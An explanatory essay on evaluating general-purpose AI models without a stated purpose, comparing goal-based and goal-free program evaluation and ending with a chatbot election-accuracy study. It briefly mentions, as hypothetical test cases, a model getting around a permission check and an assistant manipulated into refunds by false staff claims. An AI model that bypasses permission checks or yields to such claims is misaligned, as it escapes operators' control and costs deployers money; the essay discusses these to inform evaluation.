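# Can a general-purpose AI system be evaluated without a specified purpose?

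## General-purpose AI, evaluation, and what "purpose" can mean

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and was not trained specifically for any one of them. The language models behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. People use the same model to draft a letter, repair a program and ask about a rash. Developers, governments and customers rely on evaluations to find out how well such models work and how much harm they could do.

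Evaluators usually start from what a thing is for. A reading course should teach children to read, so the evaluator checks whether they can. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and people disagree about how much that matters for evaluating it. Evaluators of schools and social programs have argued since 1972 about a similar question, whether an evaluator should know a program's goals at all.

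### Models, systems and tests

Definitions of general-purpose AI use different criteria. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classifies models by what they can do. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that kind to other jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst et al., 2026) classifies models mainly by how they are trained. The developer of a general-purpose model uses self-supervision, which for a language model means hiding words in a very large body of text and adjusting the model until it fills the gaps well, and need not have any other task in mind. Chat models meet both criteria, but self-driving cars do not, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research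 Priorities* (2026) excludes them as narrow systems.

A model is also only one part of an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and official documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the definitions don't clearly separate the two. Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. An AI system is the model plus what surrounds it in use, including its interface, instructions, tools, filters and access rules. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models.

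A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. An evaluator who tested only the underlying model might have seen nothing wrong.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, "to inform decisions about their use". Safety work relies on two kinds of test in particular. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it, such as whether it can break into a server with good tools and many attempts. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as how often it gets around a permission check to finish an ordinary maintenance job. One clean success can be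 enough to show a capability, but a propensity is a rate over a set of situations that somebody has to choose.

### Evaluation by objectives

The habit of starting from goals owes a great deal to the American educationist Ralph Tyler. When he began work in the 1920s, testing in American schools mostly meant that outside experts wrote a standard test and ranked pupils against a statistical norm. Wraga (2017), in *Understanding the Tyler rationale*, recounts that while Tyler was directing a state testing program in North Carolina, he found Black and poor white pupils with no prospect of going to college memorizing Latin to score well on a Latin achievement test. Tyler concluded that the objectives behind the test were irrelevant.

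At Ohio State University in the early 1930s, he developed an alternative he called evaluation. Teachers said what they wanted their pupils to learn, and the evaluator judged the pupils against those goals, using any sound evidence, not just written tests. He took the method further in the Eight-Year Study, a national project in which about thirty high schools could ignore college entrance requirements and experiment with what they taught.

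Tyler set out the procedure in a short 1949 book, which Stanley (2009) summarizes in a dissertation on Tyler's work. The evaluator's task is to find out how far teaching "actually produced the desired results". Clear objectives come first, because without them "one has no way of telling what kind of behavior to look for". The evaluator then looks for situations that prompt the behavior, assesses the pupils before and after the course, and follows up with graduates later to see whether the change lasted.

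The hard part is turning an objective into something observable. Madaus (1967), in *Educational Objectives*, follows Tyler and asks teachers to replace verbs such as "understand" and "appreciate" with verbs for visible acts, such as computing, punctuating, or matching dates with battles. "Understands algebra" might become "solves 85 percent of a set of equations with one unknown". He borrows a cautionary example of an electronics course meant to teach students to operate and maintain a system. In class, the instructor pointed to a part, supposed it faulty, and asked what symptoms would follow. In the final examination and on the job, students had to find the faulty part from a symptom. The objective was short and everyone agreed with it, but nobody had worked out what a person who maintains the equipment does.

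Madaus wrote that a well-stated objective guarantees reliable observation, but whether it is worth pursuing depends on the needs of the pupil and of society and on the school's philosophy. He also warned that an evaluator who tests only the stated objectives can miss a course's other effects, good or bad. For this reason, the Illinois Elementary School Science Project had begun sending observers into classrooms to look for changes in pupils that nobody had predicted.

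Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Who Needs Goals?*, reduce goal-based evaluation to four steps: identify the program's goals, make them measurable, measure performance, and compare it with the goals. This approach has dominated program evaluation since the 1940s. In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator studies what a program does and avoids learning what its managers wanted it to do.

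### What a given task supplies

People who test ordinary machine-learning systems work much as Tyler did, though their job is easier in one way because the training data already contain the objective. For example, a credit-scoring model predicts from an application form whether a borrower will default. Its developer takes past loans whose outcomes the bank knows, trains the model on some of them, and tests it on the rest.

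According to Wang and colleagues, tests of such a system can be targeted, well scoped, and reproducible. The training task fixes what counts as a right answer, in this case whether each borrower defaulted, so the tests can be targeted. They can be well scoped because the model will only receive forms with one layout from this lender's applicants, and the evaluator can check that the held-back loans cover the range of incomes and loan sizes. They can be reproducible because a second team with the same records and measure will get the same figure.

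Suppose the bank sets aside 10,000 past loans to test the model, and 800 of them ended in default. The model flags 1,000 loans, of which 500 defaulted. It has missed 300 defaults and wrongly flagged 500 sound loans, so it is right about 9,200 loans, or 92 percent. A rule that flags no loans is also 92 percent accurate, but it catches no defaults. Which is better depends on how much the bank loses from a default and from turning away a sound borrower. So even when the task fixes the right answers, which mistakes matter depends on how the bank uses the predictions.

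The first difficulty in evaluating a chat model is deciding what to measure. The model was trained to predict words, but hardly any customers want it for that. Evaluators instead pick a general ability, such as reasoning or language understanding, and write questions, often multiple-choice, that should draw on it. Wang and colleagues call the link between abilities measured this way and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous".

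Scope is a worse problem, because a chat model accepts any text and often images too. Wang and colleagues mention hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and programming among its uses, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A children's story may be unsuitable for a six-year-old, a legal draft may contain invented citations or expose a client's secrets, and a program may have a security hole. The evaluator of the credit model could say which sorts of applicant the test had left out. Nobody has a comparable list of uses for a chat model, so nobody can say what share of them a test has covered.

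The loss of reproducibility is less clear-cut. Two teams that put the same thousand questions to the same model under the same settings should get nearly the same score. But a customer who rewrites the instructions or fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own examples) is using a different configuration from the one that received the published score. Wang and colleagues point out that choices like these can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

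Their broader charge is that anyone who tests a model by itself falls into a "framing trap", Selbst's earlier term for leaving out the people and institutions around a technology. This seems right as an objection to forecasts of real-world performance, but less convincing as an objection to every test of a model. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is a definite question, and an evaluator can pursue it even if nobody has said what the model is for. The three properties also return, more or less, once somebody attaches a task. A bank that adapts a chat model to predict defaults can test it on the same 10,000 loans, though the result will hold only for that bank's system, not for the model in general. In both cases, someone other than the model's developer has given the evaluation a purpose.

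### Five senses of "purpose"

Much of the confusion comes from using "purpose" to mean several things. In an invented example that helps separate these meanings, a laboratory trains a chat model and sells access to it, and a parcel company uses the model to build a customer-service assistant. Bengio and colleagues give this kind of arrangement as an example of ordinary deployment.

The developer's aim in making the model was for it to be good at as many kinds of work as possible, so that it would sell to as many customers as possible. An evaluator can do little with an aim this broad. Madaus complained of school objectives such as "responsible citizenship" and "worthy use of leisure time", which are too broad for a teacher to know what to look for, and "broadly useful" has the same defect.

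The declared intended purpose is the use that the provider, here the laboratory, states for the system in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. These might describe an assistant for writing, research and programming, and advise against relying on it for medical questions. An outsider can check a system against such a statement, which is one reason it matters so much in law. But the provider chooses the wording, possibly with liability in mind, so the declared purpose can be much narrower than the actual aim.

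The deployer also has a particular use in mind. The parcel company wants an assistant that answers questions about deliveries in English and Polish, looks up tracking records, grants refunds of up to €50 and passes complaints to a person. Tyler's method works again here, because "finds the right parcel and reports its status correctly" is an objective that any observer can check, and the company has old customer messages to test the assistant on.

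In practice, most users ask the assistant where their parcel is, but some use it for other things. One pastes in a letter from the tax office and wants a translation. Another asks whether insulin that spent a day in a hot van is still safe to inject. A third has discovered that the assistant readily gives refunds to anyone who claims to work for the company. Neither the laboratory's documents nor the parcel company's plans mention these other uses, yet the insulin question may be the most dangerous one the assistant ever handles.

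Evaluators know least about this sense of purpose. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation by approach and put only four, about 3 percent, in the group that measures the effects of AI in real use. More than half were in benchmarking, which means running systems on standard sets of tasks. Burden and colleagues chose the papers themselves, so the percentages are rough. They plausibly attribute the gap to the difficulty of studies with human participants, which face ethical constraints, take effort to organize, and run so long that new models make them outdated.

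Finally, "purpose" can mean the decision that the evaluation should inform. The laboratory has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards, while the parcel company has to decide whether to let the assistant hand out money. The same score could be enough for one of these decisions and useless for the other. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" for tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms that adopt AI use it for tests of whether a system can take over a particular job.

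Several companies faced a decision like the laboratory's in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. These tests need someone with a decision to make and a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by which steps and with what result. They do not obviously need a statement of what the AI model is for.

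So an evaluator can sometimes do without some of these purposes. The parcel company can test its assistant without knowing why the laboratory built the model, and the laboratory can measure what the model can do before the parcel company has thought of using it. The decision an evaluation is meant to inform is harder to give up, since Burden and colleagues make it part of what evaluation means. But they also count scientific understanding as a motive, and a researcher who wants to know how a model reasons may have no decision in view. Whether an evaluator needs the declared purpose, the deployer's use or the behavior of users depends on whether the evaluator is judging merit, choosing test questions, drawing conclusions from a score, claiming that a system is safe, looking for side effects or deciding which legal rules apply.

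## Goal-free evaluation: how it works and what it has found

Scriven arrived at goal-free evaluation while judging teaching materials. In 1970 and 1971 he helped review about 70 educational products, and one reached the top ten on other grounds, with no result to show on its intended outcome. In *Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation*, Scriven (1972) concluded that an evaluator might not need to be told a product's goals at all. Being told could even do harm, because an evaluator with a list of goals tends to look for those and miss other effects.

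*Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces the idea further back, to Scriven's reading of product tests by Consumers Union, the American organization behind the magazine *Consumer Reports*. To test a washing machine, its testers set criteria and standards of performance, run the machine, and compare the results with the standards. They don't ask the engineers what they were trying to do. Scriven wanted evaluators of schools and social programs to work the same way, and some of them reacted with disbelief.

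The Consumers Union tests show that a maker's declared aims need not be the standard of merit, but they don't show that an evaluator can manage without any idea of a thing's function. As Youker acknowledges, the testers take no steps to avoid learning the maker's goals and simply ignore them. They can do this because everybody knows what a washing machine is for. Youker and Ingraham (2013), in *Goal-Free Evaluation*, concede that testers judge washing machines and toothbrushes by what they are designed to do, whereas the criteria for a camp for disabled children or a neighborhood renewal scheme are vague and debatable. A general-purpose AI model also has no function as settled as washing clothes.

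### The procedure

Youker and Ingraham set only two firm requirements for goal-free evaluation. The evaluator must be independent of the people who fund, design and run the program, and someone must act as a screener. The screener serves as an intermediary between the evaluator and the program's staff, attends the first meetings, and removes any mention of goals from documents and messages before the evaluator sees them. An administrative assistant or even the client can do this job.

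Suppose a city pays for free breakfasts at ten schools, hoping to raise reading scores. The screener deletes the sentence about reading from the grant application, so the evaluator learns only that ten schools serve food from 7:30.

She first has to find out what the program is. She watches several breakfasts, looks at menus and staff rosters, and notes who comes and who stays away. She then hypothesizes that children may be less hungry by mid-morning, parents may be able to start work earlier, and caretakers may have more to clean. Youker and Ingraham report that beginners find this stage alarming because they often have to start collecting data without the list of outcomes that a goal-based evaluator receives with the program description. They say the anxiety subsides once the evaluator understands what the program does and whom it serves.

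Next she looks for the effects themselves in attendance records, interviews with parents and visits to lessons. She then has to work out whether the breakfasts caused what she found. Attendance may have risen everywhere that year, so she compares the ten schools with similar schools that serve no breakfast.

Finally she judges each effect as good, bad or neutral. In Scriven's version she compares the effects with needs, meaning what the people affected can be shown to require. If a third of the children used to arrive hungry and now don't, that counts heavily in the program's favor, whether or not the city meant to reduce hunger. An evaluator who checked only reading scores, and found them unchanged, might have called the breakfasts a failure.

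Not everyone keeps this last step. The evaluation scholar Evert Vedung removed needs from the method because he thought arguments about them wasted an evaluator's time, and Youker agrees with him. But an evaluator who follows Vedung still has to judge whether an effect is good or bad, and it isn't obvious what standard she would use. Without one, she can record a parent's earlier shift and a caretaker's extra half hour of mopping as changes, but she can't say whether either is good or bad.

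The order of work matters too, because an evaluator can't unlearn a goal. Youker and Ingraham therefore recommend that an evaluator who is doing both goal-free and goal-based evaluation start with the goal-free part. Scriven did this with an elementary school curriculum in the 1970s. Ernest House, perhaps the first person to try goal-free evaluation after Scriven proposed it, evaluated a biology course for teenagers with learning disabilities. He interviewed the staff about goals only at the end, before drafting the report.

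Not knowing the goals has a practical advantage when they change halfway through. If the city decides in January that the breakfasts are meant to improve attendance, a goal-based evaluator may have to redesign her study, but a goal-free evaluator can continue as planned, provided the change is reflected in what the schools do.

### The analogy with drug trials

Scriven compared his method with double-blind drug trials, in which neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who received the drug and who received a placebo. This keeps a doctor who hopes the drug works from favoring it, even unconsciously. Similarly, an evaluator who has never heard what the managers hope for can't tilt her findings toward it. In a passage Youker and Ingraham quote, Scriven also pointed out that drug testers have to look for side effects in "the most remote area of the symptom spectrum".

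The two kinds of blinding hide different facts, however. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, everyone knows that the drug is supposed to lower blood pressure, but the doctor doesn't know which patients took it. The evaluator of the breakfasts knows which children ate them but not what outcome was intended. If she likes the idea of free breakfasts, or warms to the grateful parents she interviews, the screener can't keep that from influencing her evaluation.

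Drug researchers also declare a purpose deliberately, naming the main outcome before a trial starts to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for an effect. Suppose the breakfasts change nothing, and the evaluator compares the ten schools with ten others on 100 unrelated measures. At the usual threshold, each measure has a one in twenty chance of showing a difference by luck, so she should expect to find about five false effects. A colleague who checks three stated goals has a 14 percent chance of finding at least one.

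Findings from a wide search are still worth following up, but as hypotheses to check on new data. In a drug trial, the placebo group partly provides that check. If headaches are as common on the placebo as on the drug, the drug probably isn't causing them. Goal-free evaluators seldom have such a group. The drug-trial analogy is a good argument for looking widely but a much weaker one for hiding the goals from evaluators, since drug researchers look widely while knowing what the drug is for.

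### Objections and replies

An old complaint is that an evaluator who ignores the program's goals will substitute her own. Marvin Alkin made a version of it soon after Scriven's paper appeared. His comment, "Wider Context Goals and Goal-Based Evaluators", argued that a goal-free evaluation still has goals, but broader ones than the program's. Scriven answers that needs are not the evaluator's preferences, because she has to show that they exist. Jane Davidson, who wrote a textbook on evaluation methods, adds that only an incompetent evaluator substitutes her own goals, and that adopting the staff's preferences instead is "not a great solution".

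Davidson is right about the staff, whose goals may be no better founded than anyone else's. But her defense makes the method hard to fault, since she can blame any bad case on the evaluator. Establishing needs also takes work that practitioners often skip. Youker's first goal-free evaluation, of a summer school in 2005, included no separate assessment of needs, even though Scriven was supervising. Youker reported only the needs that the organization seemed to be addressing, which he inferred from its activities, and this brought the organization's view back into the evaluation.

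Another objection is that screening is futile because the evaluator will guess the goals. Anyone who watches a day of lessons on feeding and dressing disabled campers can tell what the organizers want. Scriven accepted this, arguing that if a program does what its managers intend, a competent evaluator ought to be able to recognize the intention from the results. Michael Quinn Patton, another leading writer on evaluation, observed that a goal-free evaluation can produce a statement of "operating goals", the aims a program appears to have, judging by what it does. Managers can then compare these with the official goals.

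That is a useful product, but it weakens the case for keeping the evaluator ignorant of the goals, because a goal she has guessed can narrow her attention as much as one she has read. She still doesn't know which findings would please the client. Scriven compared her to a juror, arguing that courts sequester juries because an offer of money from an interested party damages a juror's credibility even if she refuses it. This is a good argument for independence, but an evaluator can get much of the same protection in other ways, for example if a third party pays her and she publishes whatever she finds.

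One objection is that a goal-free evaluator might overlook an effect that the program was designed to have. Scriven replied that real achievements should be visible without prompting, and that if they aren't, they are irrelevant. Youker and Ingraham support him with a remark by the educationist James Popham about a pitcher who sets out to pitch a shutout: the final score counts, not his good intentions. But in baseball, the rules already determine what counts toward the score.

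Scriven's reply fails for effects that are valuable but rare. For example, a course in lifting people safely might halve the risk that a camp counselor seriously injures somebody during a summer, from 2 percent to 1 percent. At a camp with 40 counselors, the chance of a summer without any such injury would be about 45 percent if nobody took the course and about 67 percent if everybody did. An evaluator who spent one summer there would often see no serious injuries in either case. The benefit matters to the campers, but to detect it she would need records from many camps over many years, which she is unlikely to collect unless she knows what to look for. Slow effects raise the same difficulty, as do most of the harms that worry people who assess AI models for safety, which are severe and, so far as anyone can tell, uncommon.

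Critics also said that nobody can check everything a program might affect. Scriven agreed, but replied that every evaluator who takes side effects seriously has this problem. They face thousands of possible variables, he wrote, and having three or four or ten of them picked out in advance is "scarcely a drop in the bucket". He was right that evaluators with a list of goals still have to look further. But the listed variables are more likely than most to have changed, because somebody spent money trying to change them. An evaluator with a small budget who ignores the list is giving up information.

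The most damaging criticism was that Scriven had provided an attitude but no method. Wayne Welch tried goal-free evaluation on the teaching materials of an occupational therapy program in the 1970s, then called for "improved methodology" and more trials. In 1991, William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Laura Leviton noted that many evaluators still made the same complaint. Youker and Ingraham answer that goal-free evaluation was never a complete model. They call it a position on what the evaluator should know, which she can combine with surveys, experiments, interviews or almost any other method. This description seems accurate, but it concedes most of the criticism, because a rule about what the evaluator shouldn't read gives her no guidance on what to measure.

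Daniel Stufflebeam took perhaps the most sensible position, recommending goal-free evaluation as a companion to goal-based evaluation. He titled his 1974 comment on Scriven's proposal "Should or Can Evaluation Be Goal-Free?", but he went on to use the method himself. In a later textbook, he and Anthony Shinkfield recommended doing one type of evaluation after the other or having two evaluators work in parallel. Scriven had also presented goal-free evaluation in 1974 as one part of a larger set of evaluations, but he later took a harder line. Youker (2017), in *Goal-Free Evaluation In Theory & Practice*, quotes him as saying that failure to use it had become a sign of incompetence, "strictly comparable to not using statistics".

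### What practitioners did

Few evaluators have taken the advice. Youker and Ingraham found 13 goal-free evaluations published between 1972 and 2009 and listed the benefit claimed for each. In four of them, the evaluators reported effects outside the program's goals. The summer school that Youker evaluated had several good effects that its organizers had not listed. Patricia Manfredi, who evaluated a consortium to support new farmers, found an unplanned effect important enough to justify continuing the program. The other two evaluations found "ripple effects" in the community from a self-help housing project and some lucky results from a course on innovation.

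These are successes, but none of the 13 entries mentions a harmful side effect. Scriven said that when others had already evaluated a program against its goals, every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of had still uncovered substantial new side effects. The published list doesn't support so strong a claim. Most of the remaining benefits on it are of a different kind, such as giving evaluators a way to proceed when relief organizations disagreed about their goals after a disaster, or helping a nursing home write goals for a training course that had none.

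Youker (2019), in *What, How, and Why?*, looked more closely at 12 cases, coding the reports and guidebooks for how the evaluators worked and why they had chosen the method. Eleven of the 12 used goal-free evaluation alongside a goal-based evaluation or as part of a larger goal-based strategy, and none of the evaluators recommended using it alone. Eleven evaluations were formative, meaning they were meant to help improve the program. Only four were summative, meaning they informed a decision or held somebody to account, and three of those were also formative. A laboratory deciding whether to release an AI model needs a summative judgment, which was the less common use in these cases.

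Ten of the 12 evaluations relied on semi-structured interviews, in which the evaluator has a list of topics but lets the conversation depart from it. Eight included direct observation. Eleven began during or after the program and had no experimental design, so, as Youker points out, the evaluators couldn't establish that the program had caused the changes they recorded. In five evaluations, a stated reason for choosing the method was to look for unexpected or unknown outcomes, and in five it was that the program was too complex to specify in advance. Only two mentioned finding out what people needed, although Scriven judged a program's merit by how well it met needs.

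Six of the 12 evaluations kept the goals from the evaluator, and in five the evaluator merely ignored them. At least five were therefore not goal-free by the two requirements Youker and Ingraham had set six years earlier. Youker has since widened the term to include the second kind, which he calls "goal-dismissive" and argues, correctly, is closer to what Consumers Union does. But the wider definition drops the blinding, which is what shocked people in 1972. An evaluator who knows the goals and also looks for side effects is doing roughly what the evaluation scholar Robert Stake had asked of evaluators in 1967, five years before Scriven's paper.

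The sample has other weaknesses. Youker chose the cases because their documents were detailed enough to answer his questions, and he says they don't represent published goal-free evaluations, let alone all goal-free evaluations. He relied on the evaluators' own accounts. Four of his 12 cases are general techniques from international development, such as Most Significant Change, which collects stories from the people involved. He counted each technique as one case, however many times anyone had used it, and the people behind these four never called their work goal-free. Youker, Ingraham and Bayer (2014) had found a similar picture in four case studies, in which evaluators used goal-free evaluation to gather qualitative data in modest-sized projects.

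Some evaluations are goal-free by accident, and Youker thinks most goal-free evaluations in history have been of this type. In 2005, anonymous donors offered to pay college tuition for graduates of the public high schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and refused to explain why. Students who had attended the district's schools since kindergarten would get full tuition, and those who came for the four years of high school would get 65 percent. People in the city argued over whether the donors wanted better education or a stronger local economy. The case shows how much an evaluator can do without a declared goal. But unlike evaluators of a chat model, these evaluators had rules that specified who would benefit and how, so they could easily identify outcomes to study, such as college enrollment or families moving into the district.

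### The two methods side by side

Several researchers have compared goal-based and goal-free evaluation directly. In 1980 John Evers, then a doctoral student at Western Michigan University, randomly selected evaluators from a list of people nationally known evaluators had recommended. He trained each of them in one of the two methods, chosen at random, and randomly assigned them college cost-control projects to review. The two groups spent their time on site differently, and the goal-free evaluators rated their own visits lower than the goal-based evaluators rated theirs. The project directors' ratings of the visits and reports did not differ significantly between the two methods.

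In *An Empirical, Evaluative Comparison of the Goal-Based and Goal-Free Approaches*, Walsh (1980) ran a goal-based and a goal-free evaluation of the same short workshop for health care professionals at the same time, and scored each against standards for a good evaluation. The goal-based evaluation met the requirements of the task better because its purpose, evidence, analysis and report fitted together. The goal-free evaluation took more time and needed an extra person as the screener, but it was better at raising issues and suggesting new ways to see the program. This result explains better than the other comparisons why practitioners nearly always pair the two approaches. Youker and Ingraham missed the study when they wrote that only two dissertations had examined the goal-free method.

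Youker (2011), in *An Analog Experiment Comparing Goal-Free Evaluation and Goal Achievement Evaluation Utility*, had two teams evaluate the same human service program, one using a goal-based method and the other a goal-free one, and asked the reports' intended users to compare the two reports. On a questionnaire, 66 percent scored the goal-based report higher and 33 percent the goal-free one. In interviews, 40 percent found the goal-based report more useful and 20 percent the goal-free one, while the rest were undecided or saw no difference. Youker judged the gap too small to matter in practice, and couldn't tell whether it came from the methods or from differences between the teams.

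He and his colleagues tried again with the camp training study, published in 2016. Thirty master's students in occupational therapy gave a one-day course to more than 40 counselors at a summer camp for people with disabilities. The course covered practical skills such as feeding, dressing and safely moving campers. Thirteen social work students evaluated the course. They were randomly assigned to a goal-based team of seven or a goal-free team of six. Their instructor trained and supervised both teams and also served as the screener.

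The goal-free team watched the training, returned to the camp to see the counselors at work, ran a focus group with seven people, interviewed an administrator and handed out a questionnaire. They also used an observation checklist, but wrote two-thirds of it before the training began. The method intends such items to come from watching the program, so these must have come from what the students already expected a training course to be like. Both teams also used existing tests of dressing, feeding and moving people, which revealed a good deal about the organizers' priorities. The goal-free team looked at the results only after they had finished collecting data.

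The 30 trainers then read both reports and rated each on 25 pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful, from −3 to +3. The goal-free report averaged 2.00 and the goal-based report 1.91. Youker and colleagues describe the difference between the two sets of ratings as marginally significant, with a 7% probability that chance alone would produce one as large. Even this overstates the evidence, because their test treats about 750 ratings as independent when they come from only 30 people.

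The lowest ratings account for the whole gap. By the published counts, readers gave the goal-based report the lowest possible rating 19 times and never gave it to the goal-free report. Without those 19 ratings, the goal-based average rises to about 2.03, slightly above the goal-free average. A single reader could have given all 19, since each reader rated 25 pairs.

In a discussion a week later, 14 of the 26 trainers taking part preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one. Those who liked the goal-based report said they knew how to read it. One critic of the goal-free report complained that it concentrated on minor details because the evaluators hadn't known what the trainers wanted to emphasize. An admirer of the goal-free report mentioned an unplanned event that day involving a gait belt, a strap that a helper holds while moving a person. The goal-free team gave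 the trainers credit for adapting to it.

The two teams' criteria are more revealing than their ratings. The goal-free team judged the course on whether it was understandable, educational, organized, approachable, flexible and applicable, which would suit almost any course. The goal-based team's list began with safety. The goal-free list left it out, although the counselors were learning to lift and feed people who could be badly hurt by a mistake. This is only one pair of student teams, and the goal-free team may well have noticed unsafe practice under another heading. Still, Scriven's critics had predicted this kind of omission, and it concerns the outcome that mattered most.

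Youker and colleagues list many limits. The evaluators were students working for course credit, and nobody asked the campers or their families anything. A deeper problem is that Evers's and Youker's comparisons measured whether people liked the evaluations, whereas Scriven claimed that goal-free evaluators find effects that others miss. To test that claim, researchers would have to give both kinds of team a program with known side effects, then count how many each team found and how many it reported that did not exist. Scriven wrote in 1974 that a few experiments would be enough to show whether the method sometimes picks up something significant at a reasonable cost. Almost forty years later, Youker and Ingraham still regretted that nobody had done them.

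### What an evaluator needs before starting

Goal-free evaluators study what a program does, so the program must already be running. At the breakfasts, the evaluator could record what happened when real children turned up, some of them late or in a bad mood. A laboratory that tests a chat model before release has no real use to observe. Its testers must write the questions and choose the tools and users for the test, and each choice rests on an assumption about how people will use the model, even if the testers never read the developer's statement of purpose. After release, evaluators can observe real use, which puts them in a position much closer to Scriven's.

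The evaluator must also be able to find people affected by the program. Four of Youker's 12 evaluations tried to collect data from every participant, which was possible because the groups were small and easy to identify. Most of the others selected participants and staff who were likely to be informative. The parcel company in the earlier example could interview a sample of its customers in much the same way. It would have more trouble finding the man who asked about his insulin, and the laboratory that built the model may not know that he exists. A model can also harm people who have never used it, such as the victims of a fraud, and an evaluator could not find them from a list of users.

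Finally, somebody has to be able to keep the program's goals from the evaluator. That is feasible for a small social program with little-known objectives, but much harder for a weekend respite service for people with dementia, whose name reveals its purpose. A general-purpose model's declared purpose is so broad that hiding it would make little difference. A screener might do more good by withholding the developer's account of which dangers the developer has already dealt with, so that testers don't skip them. But a tester who has to find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen needs to know exactly what she is looking for.

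## What makes a result good or bad when no goal is declared

An evaluator who doesn't know a developer's goals can still count how often a model invents a citation or solves an equation, but she needs a standard to call the count good or bad. Scriven based his standard on the needs of the people affected. There are several others, and they often lead to different verdicts on a general-purpose model.

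### From a measurement to a verdict

Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, defines evaluation as determining the merit, worth or significance of something. In his account, the evaluator chooses criteria (the respects in which the thing can be better or worse), sets standards (the levels that count as good, or good enough, on each criterion) and measures the thing. She then has to combine the facts with the values to reach a conclusion, a step Scriven calls the synthesis problem.

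Synthesis can decide the result by itself. Suppose the parcel company from the earlier example is choosing between two assistants. The first reports a parcel's status correctly 95 percent of the time and handles 70 percent of Polish questions well. The second scores 88 and 90 percent on the same criteria. If the company weights both criteria equally, the second assistant wins by 89 to 82.5. If it gives correct tracking four times the weight, the first wins by 90 to 88.4. Scriven considers weights like these extremely difficult to justify. An evaluator can avoid them by publishing a profile, with a separate result for each criterion, but a company that can buy only one assistant still needs a ranking.

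Strengths elsewhere shouldn't make up for some failures. Scriven uses the word "bar" for a minimum that a candidate must reach however well it does elsewhere, such as fluent Spanish for a job that requires it. The parcel company might set a bar for avoiding refunds to people who aren't owed any. Scriven also distinguishes ranking from grading, because the best item in a set may have negligible merit and the worst may be superb. Public leaderboards rank AI models, but a laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs a grade, since the safest of five models may still be too dangerous.

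Scriven says the criteria depend on the kind of thing being evaluated. People learn what makes a good clinic, including which equipment it needs, rather than learning what "good" means and then applying it to clinics. These criteria change as medicine does.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a function

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) gave the best-known philosophical argument that what counts as good depends on the kind of thing being judged. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyesight can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. But you couldn't learn that it is a good car by one of you finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Good" works more like "small", since a small elephant is not a small animal. Geach concluded that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so.

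Geach added that anyone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't yet know what "good hygrometer" means, though they know how to find out. Some words, such as "event", are too empty to supply any standard. Julius Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

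Other philosophers have replied that "good" often works this way, but perhaps not always. For example, it seems to make sense to say that it's good nobody was hurt, without naming a kind of thing. But Geach seems to be right about tools.

In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argued that some purposes are essential to a kind of tool. For example, nothing is a hammer unless it can drive in nails. A knife with a heavy handle may drive in nails too, but this doesn't make it a good knife. Von Wright also considered a carving knife that cuts mutton well but not pork. He was content to call it both good and not good, or to treat mutton knives and pork knives as two kinds.

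"General-purpose model" barely names a kind in this sense. A model that can do only one job isn't general-purpose, so breadth is part of what defines the kind, as driving nails is for hammers. A model that writes passable letters, programs and translations is therefore better, as a general-purpose model, than one that manages only letters. But breadth can't settle whether a model that is strong at programming and weak on medical questions is better than one with the opposite profile. The evaluator can split the kind, as von Wright split the knives, and judge one as a programming model and the other as a medical model, but she then introduces two purposes that nobody had declared.

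### Needs, tested on voters' questions

A standard based on needs is easiest to apply where people agree on what is needed. Voters need the right registration deadline, polling place and steps for a postal ballot. As States United's *AI and Elections* points out, these details differ between states, counties and precincts and change with every election, and a voter who gets information for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline.

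Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The nonprofit's founder reports the main results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They copied their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so the test reflected what people search for rather than what the developers had promised.

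In an October sample of chatbot answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Fewer than half of these, or 5.9 percent of all answers, contained a mistake that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

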